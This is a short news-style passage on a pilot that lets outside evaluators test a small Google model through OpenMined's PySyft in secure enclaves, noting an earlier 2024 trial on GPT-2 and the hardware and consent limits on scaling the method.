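The pilot needed years of preparation. OpenMined has worked on PySyft for nearly a decade, and security, legal and engineering staff at Google took part in the project. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an earlier form of the method on GPT-2, an old public model, with public questions. Flash-Lite is a small model, and by August 2026 it was far from Google's strongest. Running the largest models in enclaves would take much more secure hardware. A company also has to agree to the arrangement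 before any evaluator can use it.
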